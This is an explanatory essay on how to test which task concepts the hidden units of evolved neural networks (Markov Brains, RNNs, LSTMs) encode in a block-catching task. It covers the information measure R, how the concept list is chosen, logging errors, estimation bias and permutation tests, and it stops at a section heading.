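# Testing which task concepts an evolved neural network encodes, and how a concept list fixed in advance can mislead

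## Evolved networks, the block-catching task and the information measures needed

An evolved neural network gets its connections or weights from repeated mutation and selection. A program scores the behaviour of each whole network, copies the networks that behave well, alters the copies at random and repeats the process, often for thousands of rounds. Because nobody specifies what the inner parts should do, a network can do its task perfectly without its builders knowing how. To find out what the hidden units (the units that are neither sensors nor motor outputs) do, researchers write down yes-or-no facts about the task, such as "the block is large", and measure whether the hidden units carry information about them.

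A small and well-documented case is a simulated agent that catches or dodges falling blocks. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami studied it in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012; published in *Neural Computation* in 2013). Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami returned to it with more kinds of network in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018).

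### How a network evolves

Evolving neural networks is called neuroevolution. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, sort the methods by whether evolution changes only the weights or also the wiring, and by whether mutations change the network directly or change a genome that fixed rules translate into a network. They say the best-performing algorithms today leave the wiring fixed, because evolving it makes the search space enormously larger and a mutation to the wiring can easily break a working network. The 2013 experiment used a genome and evolved the wiring.

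That genome is a string of whole numbers between 0 and 255, initially 5,000 long. A program reads along the string until it finds the pair 42, 213, which marks the start of a gene. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs a component of the network has. The numbers after those set which units it reads from and writes to, and the rest of the gene sets what it computes. A random pair has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being the marker, so most random genomes would encode no network. Marstaller and colleagues therefore planted four markers in each starting genome.

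Each generation holds 100 genomes. The program builds the network that each genome encodes and runs it through all 80 starting conditions of the task. Every success multiplies the network's score by 1.1, and every failure divides it by 1.1. An agent that gets half its trials right scores 1, and a perfect agent scores about 2,048. Turning one failure into a success raises the score by 21 per cent. Because a genome's chance of entering the next generation is proportional to its score, even an improvement that small tends to spread. Selection is still random, however, and even the best genome is not guaranteed a place in the next generation.

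Then the copies mutate. Each number has a 0.5 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. Each genome also has a 2 per cent chance of losing a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers, and a 5 per cent chance of gaining a copy of such a stretch elsewhere in the genome.

Every network has exactly one parent, because the procedure never mixes two. After 10,000 generations, one can trace the most successful agent's ancestors back to the random network that seeded the run. This chain is the line of descent. Chains traced from other members of the last generation soon merge with it, so one chain is enough to represent the run's history. Any measurement that works on the final network also works on each of its ancestors.

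### Markov Brains and weighted sums

The agents in both experiments have four sensors, two motor outputs and ten hidden units (the LSTM networks described below have two sets of ten). They differ in how the units influence each other.

A Markov Brain is an evolved network of binary units joined by logic gates. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, describe it as a buffer of states and a set of components that read from and write to the buffer. At each time step, all the gates read the current states at once and write the next ones. Each gate is a lookup table. In one of their examples, a gate has two inputs and two outputs, where the first output comes on only if both inputs are on and the second only if exactly one is. The block-catching experiments allowed up to four inputs and four outputs per gate, and every table was deterministic. In the 2013 networks, a unit that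 no gate sets falls back to 0, so a bit of memory lasts only as long as some gate keeps rewriting it. Gates can also read the motor outputs, so the network can sense its own last move.

In a more conventional network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a squashing function, here the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. A single gate can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", but a single weighted sum cannot. For the 2013 comparison, Marstaller and colleagues let the wiring of the weighted network evolve as well. The 2018 comparison used two weighted designs with fixed wiring. One was a plain recurrent network, which copies ten of its output values back to its input at every step. The other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design with a more elaborate way of keeping and updating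 stored values. In both, nearly everything connects to everything, so changing one weight can disturb the whole network, whereas changing a gate affects only the units it writes to and whatever reads from them.

A Markov Brain's logic can be read directly, but tests are still needed to find out what its units represent. Marstaller and colleagues extracted the full set of rules for one perfect network. In that network, unit 6 comes on at the next step if unit 4 is off and either unit 0, a sensor, or unit 6 itself is on. Unit 6 is therefore a latch, which a block over the sensor sets and unit 4 clears. But unit 4 depends on units 2, 5 and 6, and unit 5 depends on four others. After following these dependencies around the network, it is no longer obvious what the bit in unit 6 is about. Marstaller and colleagues borrow the term "epistemically opaque" for designs like this, where complete knowledge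 of the mechanism does not amount to understanding it.

### Catching small blocks and avoiding large ones

The task descends from one that Randall Beer devised in 1996. His 2003 paper, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, returned to it and analysed a single evolved agent at length. The agent slides sideways while circles and diamonds drop straight down, and it must end up under the circles and away from the diamonds. It sees through seven distance-sensing rays and is controlled by a continuous-time network of 14 neurons. The best agent averaged 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials. It centres the object in its view, scans back and forth across it, then either settles underneath or makes a large move away. Sorting continuous signals into discrete classes is called categorical perception, and it is "active" here because the agent's movements shape what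 it senses.

Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, built a related model to study identical sensor readings that require different responses. The block-catching task uses their modifications, and this ambiguity makes the task hard.

The agent is six units wide and sits on the bottom row of a grid that wraps around at the sides. Two sensors point up from its left end and two from its right end, with a blind gap of two units between the pairs. One block falls at a time, moving one step down and one step sideways at each update, always in the same direction. The agent should catch small blocks, which are two units wide, and avoid large blocks, which are four units wide. It catches a block if the two overlap by at least one unit when the block reaches the bottom. The agent can move one unit left or right, or stay put.

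Working through the positions gives eight possible sensor readings:

| Sensors that are on | What could be overhead |
|---|---|
| None | A small block in the gap, or a block of either size out of view |
| Only the outermost one, left or right | The edge of a block of either size |
| Both on the left, or both on the right | A block of either size |
| Only the inner one, left or right | A small block, partly in the gap |
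| Both inner ones | A large block across the gap |

Only three of the eight readings determine the block's size, and none on its own shows which way the block is drifting. The agent must know the direction to be in the right place at the end, so it has to compare readings from at least two moments. This requires it to retain some information from the earlier reading.

Marstaller and colleagues state that an agent cannot solve this version without memory, but they do not show the supporting data. Those data would be useful, because van Dartel and colleagues found that agents with no internal memory could cope with ambiguous readings in their model. Those agents used the environment as an external memory, because an agent's position can depend on what it saw earlier.

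The two block-catching experiments differ in more than the size of the grid.

| | 2013 experiment | 2018 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| World (width by height) | 20 by 20 | 16 by 32 |
| Starting conditions | 80 (20 positions, 2 sizes, 2 directions) | 64 (16 positions, 2 sizes, 2 directions) |
| Score factor per trial | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Independent runs per network type | 200 | 400 |
| Runs reaching a perfect score | Markov Brains 18, weighted networks 0 | Markov Brains 154, recurrent networks 130, LSTMs 64 |

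The best weighted network of 2013 got 77 of 80 trials right, and the weighted networks were still improving when the runs ended. The share of runs that produced a perfect Markov Brain rose from 9 per cent to 38.5 per cent, but this increase is hard to interpret because the world, the scoring and some of the mutation settings all changed together. The longer fall probably helped because it leaves more time to look before committing.

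### Entropy and mutual information

To test whether hidden units carry a fact about the block, we need a measure from information theory that does not depend on how the units encode that fact.

The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*Coin example: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin 0.*

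Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that X still has once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. *Coin example: a truthful report of a fair toss shares 1 bit with the toss, and so does a report that always states the opposite, while a toss of some other coin shares nothing with it.*

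Conditional mutual information is what Y tells about X when a third variable, Z, is already known:

I(X:Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

*Coin example: if you have already seen the coin, the truthful report adds 0 bits.*

Conditioning can also increase the shared information. If you toss two fair coins, you learn nothing about one from seeing the other. But if you already know whether they match, you can work out one from the other, so the shared information rises from 0 bits to 1. Something similar can happen in the block-catching agent, where a remembered reading and a present reading may each carry little information about the block's direction but determine it together.

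### Whether such agents represent anything

Hidden units can easily share information with the world, and the sharing is often uninteresting. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, whose chip maps the scene point for point onto stored values, so the picture and the scene share a great deal of information. Yet the camera has learned nothing that will affect its future states, and everything it holds came straight through its sensor. It also stores whatever is in front of it, whereas what an agent represents ought to depend on the agent's goals. The researchers therefore count only the information that internal states share with the world once the current sensor readings are known. They call this quantity R, and it is zero for the camera.

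This accounts for the copying, but I think goals are a separate matter. A camera that always holds the previous frame could copy what it sees without having a goal.

R excludes copies of the present reading, but it does not test for goals. This delayed camera has no goals, yet its R would be above zero, because the old frame combined with the current reading shows which way things are moving. In the experiments, the goals come from selection, which favours networks that catch the right blocks.

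Other researchers doubted that the notion of representation was needed at all. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots made of parallel layers, each of which connects perception to action directly instead of passing representations to the others. The robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks may not have meant to reject representation entirely. A later history of the paper, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his remark that critics often fault it for advocating "absolutely no representation". Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, judged the approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. Marstaller and colleagues, by contrast, think the programme stalled because each added layer makes the design harder and because the approach suits only problems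 that require no past information or context.

Beer's doubts are more directly relevant because they come from analysing an evolved agent. He found no circle or corner detectors in it. The agent's behaviour depends on the object's width, but he saw no evidence that any combination of its inner neurons stands in for that width. The same neurons are active at several moments in both circle and diamond trials. He also argues that internal state alone is enough to free behaviour from the present stimulus, and every physical system has internal state. He thinks that if "representation" means only internal state that correlates with something, the claim that minds work by representations loses its empirical force.

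Beer concedes that his object never leaves the agent's view, so his task demands little memory. The block-catching task demands more because of its gap and its diagonal falls. But a positive R would not by itself convince him, because it is still a correlation, though a stricter one. He asks for internal configurations that can be reliably identified and understood as standing for the agent's goals or surroundings, which researchers can at least look for.

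Some of this quarrel is over a word with several meanings. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate three:

- **Information.** Any internal state that statistically depends on something represents it. In this sense your heart rate represents your excitement.
- **Usability.** The information must also matter for the system's goals, or come in a format that some later stage could read, or both. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that a simple linear read-out cannot extract.
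- **Use.** The state must actually affect what the system does next.

They do not rank information, usability and use, and each criterion has a weakness. Information alone gives no way to call a state *wrong*. Someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, yet their visual system carries as much information about the cup as anyone's. Usability depends on what the experimenter assumes about the system's goals and how it reads its states, and a usable state may have no effect. Showing use does not settle content either. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its snapping at prey, but they still argue over whether the activity there means "frog food" or "small moving object".

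R belongs mostly with the information sense. It adds the condition about the sensors, and it partly reflects usability when the experimenter picks facts that matter for the task, but it does not show that the network uses that information. Marstaller and colleagues say that representations, unlike sensor readings, can misrepresent, and a hidden unit can do so on a particular trial. R cannot identify such a trial because it is an average over many. A unit that is consistently "wrong" also scores as high as one that is consistently "right", like the coin report that always states the opposite.

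Asking which facts about the task an evolved network's hidden units carry, beyond what the sensors already show, is narrower than asking whether the network has representations. For the block-catcher, the obvious candidates to a human observer are the block's size, its side and its direction. But Beer warned that the terms an observer uses to describe a task may not correspond to anything inside the agent. Mutation and selection shaped the network without using the observer's list.

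## Writing the concept list and recording the network

R compares internal states with states of the world, so someone has to decide what counts as a state of the world. In the 2013 task, 80 starting conditions and 20 time steps give 1,600 possible states. Marstaller and colleagues did not expect an agent to tell all of them apart, so they described each state by four yes-or-no facts:

| Concept | Value 0 | Value 1 |
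|---|---|---|
| Sensor active | No sensor is on | At least one sensor is on |
| Side | Block is to the agent's left | Block is to the agent's right |
| Size | Small (two units) | Large (four units) |
| Direction | Moving left | Moving right |

The concept "side" needs a rule for ties. A block centred over the agent is on neither side, and neither is a block exactly 10 units away, because the grid wraps around. The researchers count the centred block as left and the distant one as right. This is arbitrary, but it leaves ten positions on each side, whereas counting both as left would have left eleven and nine.

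### Who chose the concepts, and why

Identifying one of 1,600 equally likely states takes about 10.6 bits, but four yes-or-no facts provide at most 4. Marstaller and colleagues concede that their encoding "reveals a bias in what we, the experimenters, believe are salient states", and that it underestimates how much there is to discover. It omits the block's height, for example. A unit that counted down to the landing would score only to the extent that its count correlated with one of the four listed facts.

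They add that in hindsight the four facts appear sufficient to capture the essential variations in the world. The best support for this in their results is probably that R and fitness rose together across the 200 Markov Brains at the end of the runs (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical orderings), though not across the 200 weighted networks (−0.10). So the list includes something that matters for the fitness of Markov Brains, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete. R could track fitness just as well if the agents also relied on a fifth fact missing from the list.

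For the 2018 experiment, Hintze and colleagues kept size, side and direction and dropped "sensor active". They say earlier experiments had established that an agent needs to know these three things to solve the task. One of the two works they cite is Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*. It rewarded networks for a high R as well as for good performance, and they performed better as a result. That suggests the listed concepts are useful, but it does not show that an agent needs them. Networks rewarded for encoding the listed concepts are also poor evidence that the list was right.

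There is also some evidence against "needs to know". *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes Markov Brains that evolved on an easier version of the task, with blocks one and three units wide. Some perfect agents had only two hidden units, which cannot hold three independent yes-or-no facts at once (the sensors and motors may supply the rest). Albantakis says that no account of agents working out facts about the block and then acting on them covers every starting condition or every solution, though an observer might describe some agents as working out its size and direction and then following it or moving away. She also objects more broadly that measures like R require features "preselected and categorized by an independent observer", so the information they find is meaningful to the investigator but may mean nothing to the agent.

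Some of the measure's inventors have reservations about simple lists. In *Markov Brains*, Hintze and colleagues write that groups of units generally represent compound concepts. "Large and moving left" would be one, and neither list has a separate row for it.

Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, is more explicit about the dropped concept, reporting that preliminary work suggested agents typically do not evolve representations of whether they are under the block. But "under the block" differs from "a sensor is active", because a small block in the gap is over the agent and activates no sensor. Under the 2013 definition, no experiment was needed to find that agents lack a representation of whether a sensor is active.

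### Why a concept fixed by the sensors scores zero

For a concept E, sensor readings S and internal states M,

R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

If the current readings determine the concept, the first term, H(E|S), is 0. Also knowing M cannot increase the uncertainty, and entropy cannot be negative, so the second term is also 0. R is therefore 0 for every network, random or perfect, whichever units M includes.

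The formula that Kirkpatrick derives for computing R gives the same answer:

R = H(S,E) + H(S,M) − H(S) − H(E,M,S)

When S determines E, adding E to any set that already contains S adds no entropy. So H(S,E) equals H(S), H(E,M,S) equals H(S,M), and the entropy terms cancel to zero. This holds for the frequencies in any log, however short. "Sensor active" is therefore a good control, because if an analysis program returns a nonzero value for it, beyond rounding error, there is a mistake somewhere.

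It also means that dropping the concept in 2018 could not have lowered the total R measured at the same time step.

The proof gives a check for every concept on a list. Since H(E|S,M) is never negative, R can never exceed H(E|S), and anyone can calculate that ceiling before looking at a single hidden unit. At the first step of the 80 trials in the 2013 task, the geometry gives these ceilings:

| Concept | Highest possible R at the first step (bits) |
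|---|---|
| Sensor active | 0 |
| Block overhead, including in the gap | 0.15 |
| Side | 0.62 |
| Size | 0.88 |
| Direction | 1.00 |

Side has a low ceiling because any active sensor already shows which side the block is on, given the tie rule for centred blocks. Hidden units can add information about side only while all the sensors are off. A score of 0.3 bits would be about half of the maximum for side but less than a third of the maximum for direction. The ceilings change as the agent moves, so those for later steps have to be calculated from each network's own log.

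### Recording the network

The experimenter runs the network in the simulated world from every starting condition and records the state of every unit and every concept at each step. This yields 1,600 rows for a 2013 network and 2,048 (64 trials of 32 steps) for a 2018 network. The experimenter then calculates probabilities by counting how often each state occurs. In Kirkpatrick's example, a sensor state that occurs in 2 of 10 time steps has a probability of 0.2. A combination that never occurs gets a probability of zero.

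Kirkpatrick calls these probabilities approximations because an agent visits only some of the states it could be in. But if the network is deterministic and starts each trial with its hidden units in the same state, running all the trials again would produce an identical log, so the probabilities have no sampling error for that agent on that task. Networks with probabilistic gates or noisy sensors need repeated runs.

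These rows are from the log of an invented agent that never moves. Its single hidden unit is a latch that turns on one step after the leftmost sensor does and then stays on. Both trials use a large block, which moves right in trial A and left in trial B.

| Trial | Step | Sensors | Latch | Motors | Sensor active | Side | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0000 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
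| A | 2 | 1000 | 0 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 1100 | 1 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 6 | 0110 | 1 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 10 | 0001 | 1 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 11 | 0000 | 1 | 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0001 | 0 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0011 | 0 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At step 6 of trial A the block is centred, so the tie rule sets its side to 0. Step 10 of trial A and step 2 of trial B have the same sensor reading but different latch values and directions, and R captures that difference. The "sensor active" column, by contrast, follows from the sensor column in every row.

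Marstaller and colleagues plotted R for each of their four concepts in the main units of one network, at each generation along its line of descent. They call the score for "sensor active" R-hit. If they recorded everything at the same moment, every R-hit curve must stay at zero. A curve above zero would mean either that the program used a different concept, such as "block overhead", or that it recorded the concept and the sensor readings at different moments.

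The second mistake is easy to make because each time step has several stages: the world sets the sensors, the gates compute new states, the motors move the agent, and the block drops. Suppose the program logs the concepts after the block has moved. It then pairs the reading 0001 at step 10 of trial A with "sensor active = 0", which belongs to step 11, and pairs the same reading at step 2 of trial B with "sensor active = 1". The reading no longer determines the concept's value, and the latch now helps to predict it. The latch would get a positive R-hit, although it adds only the block's direction to the reading.

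Logging the concept before the move and the sensors after it is also a mistake, because any unit that has kept a copy of the previous sensor reading then scores above zero. Deliberately comparing internal states with an earlier state of the world can be a legitimate measurement, but "sensor active" can then also score above zero and raise the curve of R against lag.

### Continuous units and motor units

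To count the states of the weighted networks, Marstaller and colleagues set every hidden-unit value below zero to 0 and every other value to 1. They argue that this does not bias R. The width of the bins used to divide a continuous variable shifts its entropy, but the shifts cancel in R, which adds and subtracts entropies.

That argument requires very narrow bins, but a single cut at zero makes the widest bins possible. Suppose a unit's value is 0.2 for small blocks and 0.9 for large ones. The unit separates the sizes perfectly, but the cut turns both values into 1, so it scores zero for size. Because the cut can remove information about a concept but not add any, the R of a weighted network after the cut is a lower bound. Markov Brains are already binary, so they lose no information.

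This weakens one of the paper's comparisons. Markov Brains evolved a higher R than the weighted networks, and Marstaller and colleagues attributed the difference to fitness, arguing that the cut could not be responsible. But the cut could explain part of the difference. If the log keeps the raw values, anyone can repeat the analysis with finer cuts.

The two experiments also differ in whether motor units count as internal. In 2013, M included the two motor outputs, while in 2018 it contained only the ten hidden or recurrent units. Including motors makes sense for the 2013 networks because gates can read them, so a motor can serve as memory. But a motor state also expresses a decision. If an agent always runs from large blocks, its motors carry information about size while it runs, even if no hidden unit still does.

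Adding motors to M can raise R but cannot lower it, so totals from the two experiments are not directly comparable. It is best to log the motors in their own columns and calculate R with and without them.

### Checking balance and correlation

A concept that is almost always true has little entropy, so a hidden unit can share little information with it. A finished log should therefore first be checked for how often each concept is 1. In the 2013 trials, size and direction split 40 to 40 at every step because neither changes during a trial. Side also starts at 40 to 40, because of the tie rule, and at least one sensor is on at the start of 30 of the 80 trials. After the first step, side and sensor activity depend on how the agent moves, so they have to be counted again for each network and each ancestor.

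The next step is to calculate the mutual information between each pair of concepts. If two concepts share information, a unit that encodes one can also score for the other. Size and direction share exactly 0 bits, because each of their four combinations occurs in 20 trials. Size and "sensor active" share about 0.02 bits even at the start, because a large block triggers a sensor from 9 of the 20 positions and a small block from 6.

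The agent's own skill can make this much worse. When a perfect agent's trial ends, a small block is always overhead and a large one never is. At that point, "sensor active" and "small" coincide except when a small block is hidden in the gap. Checking only the starting conditions would miss this overlap.

Leaving out trials can also link concepts. One of Kirkpatrick's experiments used 48 of the 64 starting conditions for evolution and held back all 16 with one combination of size and direction. If the missing trials are the large blocks moving right, every remaining block that moves right is small. Across those 48 trials, size and direction share 0.25 bits of information, so a unit that encoded only direction would appear to encode something about size too.

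Because R conditions on the sensor readings, the pairwise check should too, using I(E₁:E₂|S) for each pair of concepts E₁ and E₂. Two concepts can be independent over the whole log but dependent among rows with the same reading, just as two independent fair coin flips become dependent once you know whether they match.

If two concepts turn out to be linked, the experimenter can rebalance the trials or analyse only the steps before the agent's behaviour links them. Sometimes neither will work. In another of Kirkpatrick's tasks, an agent sees two numbers in turn and reports which is larger, and his concepts are the two numbers and which of them is larger. The numbers determine which is larger, so no choice of trials can make that concept independent of them. Calculating R for the whole list at once counts the shared information only once, whereas adding up separate scores can count it twice.

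## Measuring how much of a concept the hidden units hold

Once the log passes its checks, calculating R takes only counting and arithmetic. The definition is

R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

E is the world as the concept list describes it, M is the state of the internal units, and S is the current sensor reading. R is therefore how much knowing M reduces the uncertainty about E that remains once S is known. Since E covers only the outside world, information about the network's own past states adds nothing to R. Marstaller and colleagues point out that information about an imagined world would add nothing either.

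They reach the same quantity by subtraction. They start with I(E:M), everything that the internal states share with the world, and take away I(E:M:S), the part that the sensors share too. For a camera the two are equal, so nothing remains. They also write R as the total dependence among the three variables, minus what the sensors share with the world and with the internal states:

R = [H(E) + H(M) + H(S) − H(E,M,S)] − I(S:E) − I(S:M)

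Expanding the last two terms and cancelling gives Kirkpatrick's four-entropy formula. Kirkpatrick prefers it because it uses fewer operations, which leaves less room for rounding errors.

A third form is easier to picture:

R = Σ p(s) I(E:M|S=s)

The calculation groups the rows of the log by sensor reading. It then computes the ordinary mutual information between world and internal states within each group and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the rows. A group in which the concept never varies contributes zero.

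For one concept and one unit, the formula is the same with fewer columns:

R(concept j, unit i) = I(Eⱼ:Mᵢ|S)

R cannot exceed H(M|S) any more than it can exceed H(E|S), because mutual information is symmetric and R also equals H(M|S) − H(M|S,E). A unit that is on in 5 per cent of the rows can therefore score at most 0.29 bits for any concept, however reliably it indicates the concept when it is on.

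### A noisy sensor and three hidden units

Suppose a block is large or small with equal probability, and a single sensor reads its size correctly three times in four. The reading reduces the uncertainty about size from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, so no hidden unit can score more than the difference, 0.189 bits.

A unit that copies the sensor's current reading scores 0. A unit that always matches the true size removes all the remaining uncertainty and scores 0.811 bits, because the sensor already supplies 0.189 of the full 1 bit.

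Now take a unit that stores the previous reading. It is also right three times in four, and for a block of a given size its errors are independent of the present ones. There are four cases:

| Present reading | Stored reading | Share of cases | Probability of the true size, from the sensor | Probability of the true size, from sensor and unit | Information added (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9/16 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
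| Right | Wrong | 3/16 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | Right | 3/16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −1.32 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The unit's R is the average of this column, weighted by how often each case occurs, and it equals 0.143 bits.

Two of the values are negative. Lizier (2014) calls these row-by-row values "local" in *JIDT*, a paper presenting a software toolkit for such measures, and notes that they are negative where one variable is misinformative about the other. Averaging the rows to get R hides these cases, but the local values can show them.

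So a raw sensor trace counts as knowledge of size under R, even though the unit in the table does no processing. Two units that store the last two readings jointly score 0.258 bits, and a long enough chain of such units would come arbitrarily close to 0.811 bits by copying alone. Kirkpatrick states that R is not entirely independent of the sensors, since internal states often depend on earlier inputs.

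Adding the previous reading to S, alongside the present one, lowers the storing unit's score to 0, while the unit that matches the true size still scores 0.668. But if a Markov Brain is deterministic and starts every trial in the same state, the full sequence of past readings determines the state of every hidden unit. Conditioning on the whole sequence therefore makes R 0 for all such networks, including the perfect ones. Everything R detects in them is some kind of sensor trace, and the networks differ in how much they process it. To test whether a unit does more than store readings, an experimenter can calculate R for a column of delayed sensor readings from the same log and check whether the unit scores higher.

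### Units that are informative only alongside the sensors

A hidden unit can also have a high R when it tells us nothing about E by itself. Let E and S be independent fair coins, and let M be on exactly when the two differ (M = E XOR S). The unit is on half the time whatever E is, so I(E:M) is 0. But the sensor reading and the unit together determine E, so H(E|S) is 1, H(E|S,M) is 0, and R is 1 bit. The three-way term I(E:M:S) is −1, and R subtracts it from I(E:M), which adds 1 bit.

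A block-catching agent could easily have a unit like this. For example, an agent that stays still might have a latch that comes on one step after a block first touches any sensor, and so records that a block has already been in view. An outermost sensor is on alone when a block enters the view and again when it leaves. If only the left outermost sensor is on, the block is entering and moving right if the latch is off, or leaving and moving left if the latch is on. The directions are reversed for the right outermost sensor. Across these moments, the latch alone gives no information about direction, yet it scores 1 bit for direction.

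Hintze and colleagues report that the three-way term is mostly negative. Internal states and sensors together therefore usually carry more information about the world than the sum of what each carries alone, and an analysis that used I(E:M) and ignored the sensors would miss much of what evolved networks hold. However, R measures what a unit's bit adds when the sensors are also known, so it cannot be read as the meaning of the bit itself.

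That matters most when the agent's own behaviour has made the sensor readings depend on the concept. Suppose a unit is only a clock, off in the first half of every trial and on in the second, and the sensors are on half the time in the first half, whatever the block's size. By the second half, the agent has moved under the small blocks and away from the large ones, so (ignoring the gap) the sensors are on for every small block and off for every large one. The clock runs identically for both sizes, but its R for size is 0.311 bits, more than twice the score of the stored reading, because it shows when the sensor reading indicates the size.

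Some agents store information in their position. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (Candadai, 2021) describes simulated agents that had to judge the relative sizes of objects falling one after another. Some of them moved so far from an object that their position alone indicated its size.

Calculating R separately at each time step, with one row from each trial, fixes the problem with the clock, because the clock then has the same value in every row and scores 0. Candadai draws this distinction between pooling all time points and measuring information "in time", and reports that in earlier work only the time-resolved analysis could show whether predictive information came from the agent or from its environment. This method needs enough trials, though, and the 2013 task has only 80 rows at any one step, compared with 1,600 when pooled.

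### Chance agreement in a finite log

Calculating R from observed frequencies, known as plug-in estimation, tends to give too high a value. *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity* (2019) explains that this method underestimates conditional entropies in limited samples and so overestimates conditional mutual information, even between unrelated variables. For example, if you toss two unrelated coins 20 times, the four combinations will rarely occur in exactly the proportions expected under independence, and any deviation produces a positive estimate of shared information. Averaging over repeated experiments doesn't remove this error, because there are no negative estimates to offset the positive ones.

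The size of the error is easy to work out. For two independent variables with r and s possible values and n observations, the expected plug-in estimate is (r−1)(s−1)/(2n), according to *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026). That is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 turns it into bits. R averages one such estimate per sensor reading. A reading with few rows has a large error but a small weight, and the two effects cancel exactly, so every reading adds the same amount. With K for the number of values each variable can take and N for the number of rows, the total is

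bias ≈ K_S (K_E − 1)(K_M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), a paper about measuring unfairness in classifiers, proves the same formula for conditional mutual information. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that every combination of values can occur.

For a single yes-or-no concept, eight sensor readings and 1,600 rows, it gives:

| Units taken jointly | Joint states | Expected chance score (bits) |
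|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.69 |

For one unit the error is negligible, at least if the rows are independent. For ten units the formula gives an impossible figure, because a yes-or-no concept has at most 1 bit to share. It breaks down because ten units, eight readings and one concept have 16,384 combinations, so 1,600 rows must leave at least 90 per cent of them empty. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) handles missing combinations in ordinary mutual information by replacing the full count of combinations with an effective one. The usual significance test fails for the same reason. It relies on the chi-squared distribution, which is a good approximation only if each combination has some cases, according to *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017). Many networks will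 visit far fewer than 1,024 hidden states, which reduces the problem, but the experimenter has to count the states each one visits.

Even a deterministic network needs a correction, because the value of R can be a coincidence even when it is calculated exactly from all 80 trials.

Eleven hidden units, one more than these agents have, provide 2,048 joint states, enough to give each of the 1,600 rows its own. Imagine that they start every trial in a different state and never enter the same one twice in the whole log. Each state occurs in one row, and that row belongs to one block with one size. H(E|S,M) is therefore 0 and R reaches its ceiling. It would also reach its ceiling if the experimenter threw away the sizes and labelled each trial by tossing a coin. The hidden state works like a serial number: it identifies the trial, and the trial determines every fact on any list. Nothing in the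 network has to treat large blocks alike. (A trained probe tested on trials it has not seen would expose this.)

Even a single unit is more likely to match a concept by coincidence when the rows depend on each other. A block's size stays the same for all 20 steps of a trial, and a latch may hold its value for most of them. Suppose 200 rows with the same sensor reading come from 20 trials, and the unit keeps one value throughout each trial. Those rows contain only 20 independent pairs of size and unit state, so the expected chance score for that reading rises from 0.0036 to 0.036 bits.

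Rather than patch the formula, it is safer to measure the chance score directly. Lizier's toolkit uses permutation tests for this purpose, which compare the real score with scores from shuffled data. For the block-catcher, the procedure would be:

1. Keep each trial's record of sensor readings and hidden states intact.
2. Deal the 80 size labels out again at random, one per trial, so that 40 trials are still "large" and 40 "small".
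3. Recalculate R.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or so.

The average of the shuffled scores is the baseline, and a real score above 95 per cent of them is unlikely to be luck. The serial-number network fails this test because its shuffled scores are as high as its real one. Side can vary within a trial, so the experimenter shuffles it by moving the whole 20-step sequence of side values from one trial to another.

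Shuffling individual steps would break up each run of 20 identical size labels, so a latch that holds its value could hardly ever match the shuffled labels by chance. The baseline would then be too low, and far too many units would appear to hold the concept. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a related failure, in which the data drift during training. Its suggested remedies include shuffling within blocks of training time and estimating across an ensemble of runs.

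Shuffling by trial has a mild flaw too. It breaks the link between size and the sensors as well as the link between size and the hidden units. In the real log, the block is always large when both inner sensors are on, so a unit can score from that reading only after shuffling. This tends to make the baseline slightly too high. Leaving the three readings that determine size out of both the real and the shuffled calculations removes this part of the problem.

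### R in the 2013 evolution runs

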